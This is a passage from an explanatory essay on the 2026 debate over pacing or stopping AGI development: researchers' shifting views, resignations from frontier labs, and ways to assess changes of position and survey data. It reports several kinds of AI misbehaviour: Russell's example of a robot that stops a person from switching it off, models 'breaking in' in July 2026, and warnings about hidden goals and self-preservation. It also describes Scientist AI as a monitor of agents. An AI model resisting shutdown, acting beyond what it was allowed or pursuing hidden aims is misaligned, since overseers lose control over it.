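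Even that is probably generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice a company that sets its newest model aside for two weeks can go on doing research with the previous one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave these median delays:

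| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model's figure was slightly too low. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial". They were measuring different things, as a company can lose its place in a close race by waiting six weeks while barely postponing the danger, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland's figures are highly uncertain and depend on his group's assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, but the delays would be short even if the true figures were several times higher.

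Lifland welcomed the waiting periods, partly as practice, and supported the proposals for testing and evaluators, but he disagreed about how much time people need. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies cannot be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

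Others thought even Amodei's proposals went too far. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said a few days before the first essay that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies in the race, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) said Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country.

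Bessent and Lifland agree that America's lead is too short for it to pause alone for long. Bessent takes this as a reason not to pause, while Lifland takes it as a reason to seek an agreement with China. Amodei, who puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, wants to spend part of it on safety. His proposal is the easiest of the three to carry out, but it is enough only if a few months or a year of extra research would make a large difference.

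Häggström also objected that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, and he supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have also defended SURA. Scott Alexander, who in 2015 criticised OpenAI's plan to share its research, has argued against SURA.

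Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, used hypothetical figures to argue against one company stopping alone. In his example, things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, but only 60% if a rival does. The chance is therefore 60% if Anthropic stops, and 70% if it continues and is as likely as not to build the most powerful AI. But supporters of SURA expect that a leading company that stopped and explained why would alarm governments and competitors into taking more care. On these figures, stopping would be better if it raised the chance of things going well under a rival from 60% to more than 70%.

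## Researchers who turned against the work, and those who did not

Anyone who works at an AI company can quit on their own, just as supporters of SURA want a whole company to stop on its own. One researcher's departure slows the race far less than a company's withdrawal would, but it needs nobody else's agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio became the best-known critics of the technology they had helped to create, while LeCun thinks they are wrong.

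### Hinton

Hinton worked on neural networks for about forty years, and for much of that time most of his field thought they led nowhere. He joined Google in 2013. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that he was pessimistic because governments would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker, which reported the conversation in a profile of Bostrom, noted that Robert Oppenheimer had said much the same about building bombs. Hinton also told the magazine that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and gave a baby's control of its mother as the exception.

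When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he had already feared that AI would be misused and doubted that humans could stay in control for at least eight years. His estimate of when machines would become smarter than people had changed. He told The New York Times that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but "Obviously, I no longer think that." Two days later he predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

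He gave two main reasons. Large language models contained far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so their method of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model could also learn different things at once and pool the results exactly, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He was 75 and also said he was getting too old for technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a mid-career researcher would have. He told the Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." People who make the build-first argument start from the same premise, but they also claim that they would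 be more careful than the others.

At first Hinton warned about AI but did not call for a pause. He told CNN that he had not signed the spring 2023 letter calling for one because China would carry on if America stopped. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional halt to developing superintelligence. By then he had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In August 2025 he still expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, the same range he had given two years earlier. He now proposed giving machines something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, the one exception he had mentioned in 2015, although nobody knows how to do this.

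### Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, was more dismissive than Hinton. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that most people didn't realise how primitive AI systems were, and that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. That month he also signed an open letter asking for more research on making AI safe, as did Hinton and LeCun, so he thought the subject worth studying even though he believed the danger was a long way off.

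In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a Senate subcommittee that he and Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might come within a few years or a couple of decades. He had called for a moratorium that spring. *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction* (2025) reported that "no one paused" and that he was just as worried two and a half years later.

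In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". Most companies train their models to be helpful or to complete tasks, which he thinks can give the models hidden aims. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that researchers would instead train Scientist AI only to understand the world and give honest estimates of what is true or likely, regardless of whether anyone likes the answers or acts on them. People could then use it to oversee an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

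The proposal resembles the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012, and part of Yudkowsky's reply to him still applies, because somebody has to specify which harms the system should look for. Bengio's version improves on the tool because the check could run automatically on every action, without a person having to read a plan too long to follow. It also faces a commercial problem, because agents sell better than tools. Bengio has since extended the design and thinks developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without making it less safe. When Wiblin interviewed him about this in April 2026, critics doubted that the guarantees would hold in practice and thought the system might arrive too late to matter, because keeping up with the frontier costs so much.

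In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem, but now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His optimism did not extend to the companies. Three months earlier he had warned that building machines much smarter than people, with goals of preserving themselves, would be dangerous. In February, at the launch of an international report on AI safety that he chairs, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

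Bengio (2026) addressed his letter of 8 October 2026 to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' arguments because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, "believing what I needed to believe". He had told himself that catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT came out he could no longer keep this up, and the thought of his children and grandchildren made it unbearable. He now wondered whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

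He granted that people had real reasons to stay at a frontier lab, above all its information and resources. But he thought the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough, that neither America nor China was ready to build AI safely, and that regulation would not come in time. So he told anyone who truly prioritised safety to leave. He wrote that LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, lacked time and "people like you".

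That makes the letter partly a recruitment advertisement, though it is open about this. The sentence "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is a harder problem. Taken literally, it would rule out LawZero's own systems, since a design meant to be safe can still have a flaw. Bengio clearly wants careful people to build powerful AI by a different method. He disagrees with the companies about how to build it and how fast, but like their founders, he believes it matters who builds it.

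### Russell and LeCun

Stuart Russell was worrying about what would happen if AI research succeeded before most of his colleagues thought it could. The 1995 textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, from which a large share of AI researchers learned the subject, ends with the question of what happens if the field succeeds. In 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, compared humanity to people who get a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that it should call when it gets here. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* took up Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that pursue a purpose we didn't quite intend. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

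Stuart Russell is about as worried as he was in 2019, but he now demands more. Back then he mostly wanted researchers to design AI differently. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. He said the prohibition merely required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

LeCun has been equally consistent on the other side. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave social animals that wish because it helped them compete with one another, and a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in.

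Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year with the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If a nearby person might switch the robot off and it can stop them first, it will, because that improves its chance of fetching the coffee. It needs no wish to dominate. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". They then disagreed about whether engineers can write those safeguards. Russell thinks nobody can list in advance everything a machine ought to leave alone, while LeCun expects engineers to get the safeguards right gradually, as they did with jet engines.

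LeCun dismisses the danger of AGI even though he expects it about as soon as Hinton does. He thinks that language models alone will never reach human level, but in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which falls within Hinton's range. The same month, he called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." Hinton's shorter forecast explains the timing of his warning only because he already doubted that people could control such a machine.

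LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. After discussing the future of AI with LeCun and Bengio, Daou wrote in *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026) that the most compelling thing about the exchange was how far apart their views were. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July 2026 count against the idea that developers will reliably supply the safeguards. LeCun can answer that those were language models, which he has long said nobody can make fully controllable, and that his own designs would have limits built in. He has not yet shown this in a system nearly as capable.

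### What the collective statements asked for

People often cite three public statements together as evidence that experts oppose AGI, although their requests are very different. The Future of Life Institute organised the first, in March 2023, and the third, in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety organised the second.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
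|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | The risk of extinction from AI | Developing superintelligence |
| What it asks | That all labs stop at once, with a government moratorium if they won't | That reducing the risk be "a global priority" | A prohibition |
| When that ends | After at least six months | No term | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
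| Bengio and Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the statement that left them free to continue their work, which is consistent with the build-first argument. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and Dario Amodei later explained that he had thought the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. Their signatures are good evidence that they took the danger seriously, or at least wanted people to think they did, but not that they opposed AGI.

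The pause letter was in one way the most demanding of the three, because it would have stopped work already under way at several companies. But the pause would have been short and would not have covered smaller models. The 2025 statement would have stopped less work when it came out, but the prohibition it called for might last for decades. It applied to a machine that did not yet exist, which perhaps made it easier for people outside the companies to sign.

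A missing signature also does not always mean opposition. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, supports "the right kind of global prohibition" on superintelligence. In the discussion under his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he had not signed mainly because of the clause on public support. He wanted to think through how much support a technology should need, beyond what ordinary democratic decisions require, once it is safe. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did sign.

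By September 2026, company leaders' statements had moved closer to Bengio's. He wrote that when he briefed the UN Security Council on that summer's incidents, Altman and Amodei gave speeches "very similar to mine". Bengio did not take this as agreement. He thought chief executives who believed they had a choice would have acted differently.

### Two departures from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on making models more capable, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes",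 while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon described his change as slow. According to Huxiu's summary of New York magazine's interviews with eight people who left frontier labs, the job at first felt to him much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the end he was frightened of the models he was about to help train, or at least of the ones after them. He told TIME, in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, that "it takes some time to fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing might well go wrong.

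His accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen little of how it behaves over time. But he left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of wanting to push up the company's value. He still owns a stake in OpenAI.

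Forlini (2026) put the post's views at more than 150 million in two days and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. That is a fair criticism of the post, but he did suggest remedies in interviews. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* reports that he hoped the summer's incidents would make agreements on pace between American labs more realistic, and that he thought a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary in extreme circumstances. Although he chose to abstain from the work himself, he mostly wanted the companies to agree on its pace.

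Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he later clarified that he considered current models low risk and was worried about systems that had improved themselves many times over. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Neither resigned. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon and Hubinger had considered the same reasoning about competitors,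 but only Hubinger found it good enough to keep working there.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". They felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He did not single Anthropic out for blame, but he thought the company had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck.

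Benton thought that even holding progress at its current pace "could be a win", and that engineers could build the means to do it. But the political will was missing, and he doubted it would appear "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He thought an intelligence explosion could begin inside one of them without the public knowing. He was therefore joining METR to help show that independent checks are possible. The day after his essay appeared, Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that Benton would need in his new job.

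Others left that year for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying that the world was in peril, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons" (Hawley, 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Of the eight people New York magazine interviewed, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Huxiu concluded that these people had known about the dangers when they joined, and that some had joined because of them, but that they had since lost trust in the companies.

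### Inside or outside

Coxon told TIME that the colleagues he consulted had mostly agreed with him about the risk. They stayed because of a kind of fatalism, believing the race would happen anyway and that they could only work quietly and make their own part of it as safe as possible.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, examines this reasoning in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024). It thinks that most jobs at these companies, including those in sales and marketing, speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and that people should generally avoid work that mainly has this effect. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would take the job. A company that makes an offer probably expects the candidate to do the work better than its next choice would, and the high salaries suggest that it is short of good people. If the work is harmful,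 the person hired would therefore do more harm than the next choice. This also answers Hinton's "normal excuse", since few people could have done his work as well or as early.

The same reasoning supports staying in a job that makes AI safer. The company will keep training models whether or not its safety team is any good. If the team's most careful member resigns, the next model will come out at about the same time, but someone less careful will have tested it.

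This is a strong argument because some of the work can't easily happen anywhere else. Normally, only insiders can study a model before its release, decide how it should behave or protect it from theft. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that much safety research needs privileged access to the latest models and the computers that run them. Good practice at one company may also spread to others. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with prompting similar documents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Anthropic has since weakened its own. Insiders are also believed when they speak, and people took Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan seriously because making the plan is his job.

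Carlsmith accepts much of the critics' case but still joined Anthropic. He gives a "double-digit" probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Someone will write that document if the company is going to sell Claude to millions of people, and it is hard to see how a worse one would benefit the world.

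Critics reply that safety work also keeps the race going by making models pleasant and reliable enough to sell, and by reassuring customers, legislators and new recruits. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that if careful people refused to work at these labs, a whole community would see that it may need to restrict them, and that those who accept jobs there make the labs look respectable. A resignation can have some of the same effect as a refusal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) found in *AISN #81* that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, although calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives that week added to it. Each further resignation will probably have less effect, and few of those who leave will reach 150 million people.

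The benefit of inside information may also be smaller than insiders suppose. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris guessed that working at a frontier company would tell him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. He runs Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, so he hears more than most outsiders do. Two and a half months is also worth more when models are changing quickly. His estimate covers only information, and a person who leaves also loses access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power.

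A more personal objection is that the job changes the person. 80,000 Hours warns that people may come to take the risks less seriously because those around them do, and that shares which vest over several years make it hard to leave when they should. OpenAI used to put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, but stopped in 2024 after an outcry. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family, and admitted that this gave him a conflict of interest. A reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected his thinking and that his friends and status at work were a bigger source of bias.

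The effect of a researcher's departure depends on the job they left. Coxon was making models more capable, so his departure slowed that work a little and did not reduce safety work. Anthropic lost a safety researcher when Benton left, and whether the move did more good than harm depends on how much METR can see and publish. The main weakness of Bengio's October letter is that he addressed it to the people who care most about safety. If only they obey it, the companies will keep the people who worry least. The letter would do more good if it persuaded the people who make models more capable.

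Staff who remain can also act together, as they did in July's statement on pacing. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within OpenAI and Anthropic. Such pressure works only while the people applying it still work at the company and it believes they might leave. 80,000 Hours therefore tells anyone who takes one of these jobs to be willing to quit.

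Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he would stop if he ran an AI company and saw a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he only suspected this, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve, and he could not name a test result in advance that would settle it. An employee who waits for a clear sign to stop may have the same trouble, because each new model is likely to seem only a little more worrying than the one before.

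## How changes of position are documented

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but in 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. He may well have changed his mind, but the signatures alone don't prove it, because the two texts asked for different measures on different kinds of AI system. Much of the evidence about changes of position has this weakness. Writers put quotations from different years side by side, and readers have to work out whether they conflict.

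### Four questions to ask of two statements

Before treating two statements as a change of stated position, it helps to ask:

1. Did the same speaker make both?
2. Did "AGI" mean the same thing each time?
3. Was the speaker answering the same question?
4. Did the speaker attach the same condition?

Changes in a company's position are harder to interpret than a person's because its members come and go. By the end of 2024, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there, so the company's position could change without any one person changing their mind. It is still fair to hold a company to a promise, such as the one in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer rival, because such a promise is worth little if it lapses whenever the people who wrote it leave.

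The same speaker can also mean different things by "AGI" at different times, as OpenAI did in its charter and in its 2026 promise of "a personal AGI" for everyone.

Hinton said in 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because China would carry on if America stopped. A prohibition that covered China would meet that objection, so he could sign the later call for a prohibition without giving up his earlier reason. Similarly, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the tools to slow AI down, so a signer who later opposed using them would not be reversing position.

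Conditional positions need the most care. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026 and explained that a pause in 2023 had "made little sense" because models were then too weak to learn much from. If he had always meant to slow down once models were strong enough, his position did not change. But a condition that someone explains years later is weaker evidence than one they wrote down beforehand, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic changed its position in February 2026, when it rewrote that policy to make a pause depend on its rivals.

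### Forecasts, audiences and conduct

A person can change their forecast of when AGI will arrive without changing their view of whether to build it. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. He had long said five to ten years, then three to five at the start of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported the interview under the title *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (roughly, "Hassabis, shelved by Google, changes his tune on AGI"). It wrote that his attitude to AGI had changed, but the evidence it gave was mostly about dates.

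Hassabis's view of how AGI should be built seems to have changed much less. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Amodei both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). That July, Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' statement, listed him in a comment on it among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. In October he objected to regulating something that people do not yet fully understand, and said that bad regulation does more harm than too little. That put him at odds with many legislators, but opposing hasty laws is consistent with wanting the leading developers to agree on a slower pace.

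Hassabis moved his date for AGI earlier without choosing an easier definition. In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", in which a developer would give an AI all the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Greg Brockman of OpenAI announced "the AGI era" in September without naming any test. The two could therefore agree on what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

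Comparing forecasts for AGI with forecasts for superintelligence causes similar confusion. QbitAI reported that Hinton said in September 2026 superintelligence might be 5 to 10 years away. In August 2025 he had given 5 to 20 years for AGI. He may have shortened his forecast considerably. He may instead have used both terms for much the same kind of machine, since his earlier figures were for machines smarter than people.

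People also say different things to different audiences. In spring 2023 Anthropic told the public that it did not want to speed up progress, while promising investors in a fundraising document a far stronger model than any then available. The company is very unlikely to have changed its mind in between. Altman's public posts and private email from 2015 differ in the same way. Comparing statements made to the same audience is therefore the safest way to identify a change of position.

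People sometimes act against their stated position without changing it. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the month he founded xAI. Founding the company is a good reason to doubt how much he wanted a pause, but it doesn't show that he had stopped asking for one.

### Court exhibits

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's founders comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and the company. Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to him or who had told the truth.

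The emails are still excellent evidence because they are dated, their writers did not expect the public to read them, and each side had lawyers looking for mistakes in the other's account. Without them, outsiders would not know that Altman asked governments to regulate AI and, within three months, proposed building it before Google did.

Court exhibits are selective because lawyers choose them to win a case. In January 2026 Musk's side quoted damaging lines from Brockman's private notes of 2017, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages, which it said changed the meaning of those lines. The case was also about who controlled OpenAI and who would profit from it, so the exhibits contain far more about shares and job titles than about whether AGI would be safe. The founders may have discussed danger at length in person, so even if they seldom did so in the published emails, that is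 weak evidence of how much they worried.

### Web pages, tax returns and books

Archived web pages are the best evidence of unannounced edits. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of public pages, but only now and then. Two copies can show that a company changed a sentence between March and June, but not the exact day, who ordered the change or why. Press reports from the time are sometimes just as useful. They preserved the word "safely" in OpenAI's 2015 announcement after it had disappeared from the company's own page.

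An officer signs an organisation's American tax return under penalty of perjury, which discourages false statements, but the public usually sees the return many months after the year it covers. OpenAI began using the term "AGI" in its returns six years after its charter, so dating the company's ambitions from the returns would place them years too late.

Investigative books can report conversations that nobody wrote down, but they depend on who agreed to talk. Altman cooperated with Keach Hagey for *The Optimist* (2025), while OpenAI did not cooperate with Karen Hao for *Empire of AI* (2025). Former employees with a grievance also often have more reason to speak than contented ones.

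Witnesses also forget dates. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places the argument in which Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" at Musk's 2013 birthday party, while The New York Times places it at his birthday party in July 2015. If Isaacson is right, the argument came before Google bought DeepMind and could help explain why the purchase alarmed Musk. If the Times is right, it came after Altman had written to Musk about a rival to Google, so it cannot have started that conversation. Page and Musk may also have had this argument more than once.

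### Trackers of company commitments

Several groups now keep lists of what AI companies have promised and watch for changes. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary safety commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Press coverage made the removal look like a retreat. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to its site to make this clear, so the removal apparently did not reflect a change of position.

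Trackers also make companies that promise a lot look worse than companies that promise little. Anthropic published detailed rules in 2023, with thresholds and deadlines, so outsiders can list every rule it later loosened. If a company only promised to "take safety seriously", trackers have nothing specific to compare its later positions with. Trackers should therefore report how many promises each company made alongside how many it broke.

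### A dossier on Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute published a short history of Anthropic and recursive self-improvement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) promoted a statement asking people to "curb Anthropic's political influence". The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of wearing "two faces", warning the public about self-improving AI while telling investors it was a competitive advantage.

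The institute openly opposes the development of superintelligence, but its dossier is still worth consulting because it links most of its claims to sources that readers can check.

The evidence for the claim that Anthropic has "spent years telling the world to slow down" is Anthropic's "Core Views" essay of March 2023 and Amodei's essay of September 2026. "Core Views" warned that rapid progress could be dangerous and said how Anthropic would restrain itself, but it did not ask the rest of the world to slow down. So Anthropic had warned of danger for more than three years, but had publicly asked for pacing for only a few months.

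The dossier then quotes Anthropic's 2023 fundraising document, which offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The quotation is accurate, but TechCrunch's article explained that the phrase referred to "constitutional AI", a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow a written set of principles. Developers use it largely to make models behave better with less work from human raters. The method does use AI to help train AI, but this is very different from a machine designing its successor. The dossier omits the document's more telling prediction, that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.

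The institute also quotes Anthropic as saying in 2026 that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". The quotation comes from *When AI builds itself*, which also says that "we are not there yet" on full recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical research, summarises that essay as a scale that runs from people writing all the code, through today's agents passing work to other agents, to agents designing and training the next model. The dossier defines recursive self-improvement as AI that can build itself, which is the far end of the scale, but presents evidence from the middle as proof that the loop is "in full swing".

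The dossier's strongest item is about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did drop its general promise to pause, though the dossier omits the weaker promise that replaced it. The institute also says that Anthropic removed "key tripwires" for self-improvement, yet it quotes a statement in the company's share prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. So the policy must still have contained such a threshold, although crossing it no longer obliged the company to stop whatever its rivals did.

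Other items in the dossier are accurate but incomplete. Anthropic did withhold its support from a Californian safety bill in 2024 until legislators weakened it. One change prevented the state from suing careless companies before a catastrophe happened. Even then, Amodei wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. The dossier leaves out that Anthropic endorsed a later Californian law before it passed in 2025. That law requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans.

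It also says that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. According to Infobae's report on the prospectus, the figure covered code contributions across the whole company in September 2026. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.

The dossier ends with Evan Hubinger's remark that AI could kill everyone, without his later clarification about current models.

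Anthropic defends itself with its Race to the Top argument. Amodei restated it, along with his proposals for slowing the whole field, twelve days after the dossier appeared. The company had already defended its revised policy on similar grounds, saying it would not pause while careless rivals carried on.

This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because a company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone, but it does little to answer those who think the work is too dangerous for Anthropic to do at all. The dossier documents a company that was automating its research quickly while warning about where that might lead. The best support for that description is not a quotation but METR's finding, cited from The Verge, that Anthropic's AI use had nearly doubled the pace of development. The revised policy is the only well-supported change of position in the dossier.

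### The AI Impacts surveys

Founders and famous critics leave plenty of documents, but most AI researchers never write an essay on whether to build AGI, so surveys are almost the only record of what they think. The longest series comes from Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts had not published the 2024 results by October 2025.

The project writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, offered them $50 each, and described the subject as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting only people who worry about risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

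| Year | Conferences and journals | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 70% |

The survey defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This is far more demanding than OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most economically valuable work". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption, so they estimated when such machines would become possible and could not answer that nobody should build them.

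The best-known question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions: one with no time limit, one about the next hundred years, and one about people losing control of advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

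Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' view that the questions steered people towards alarm, partly by assuming that human-level AI would arrive. Others suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this suspicion by noting that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because it frightens them. Some groups did reply less often. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

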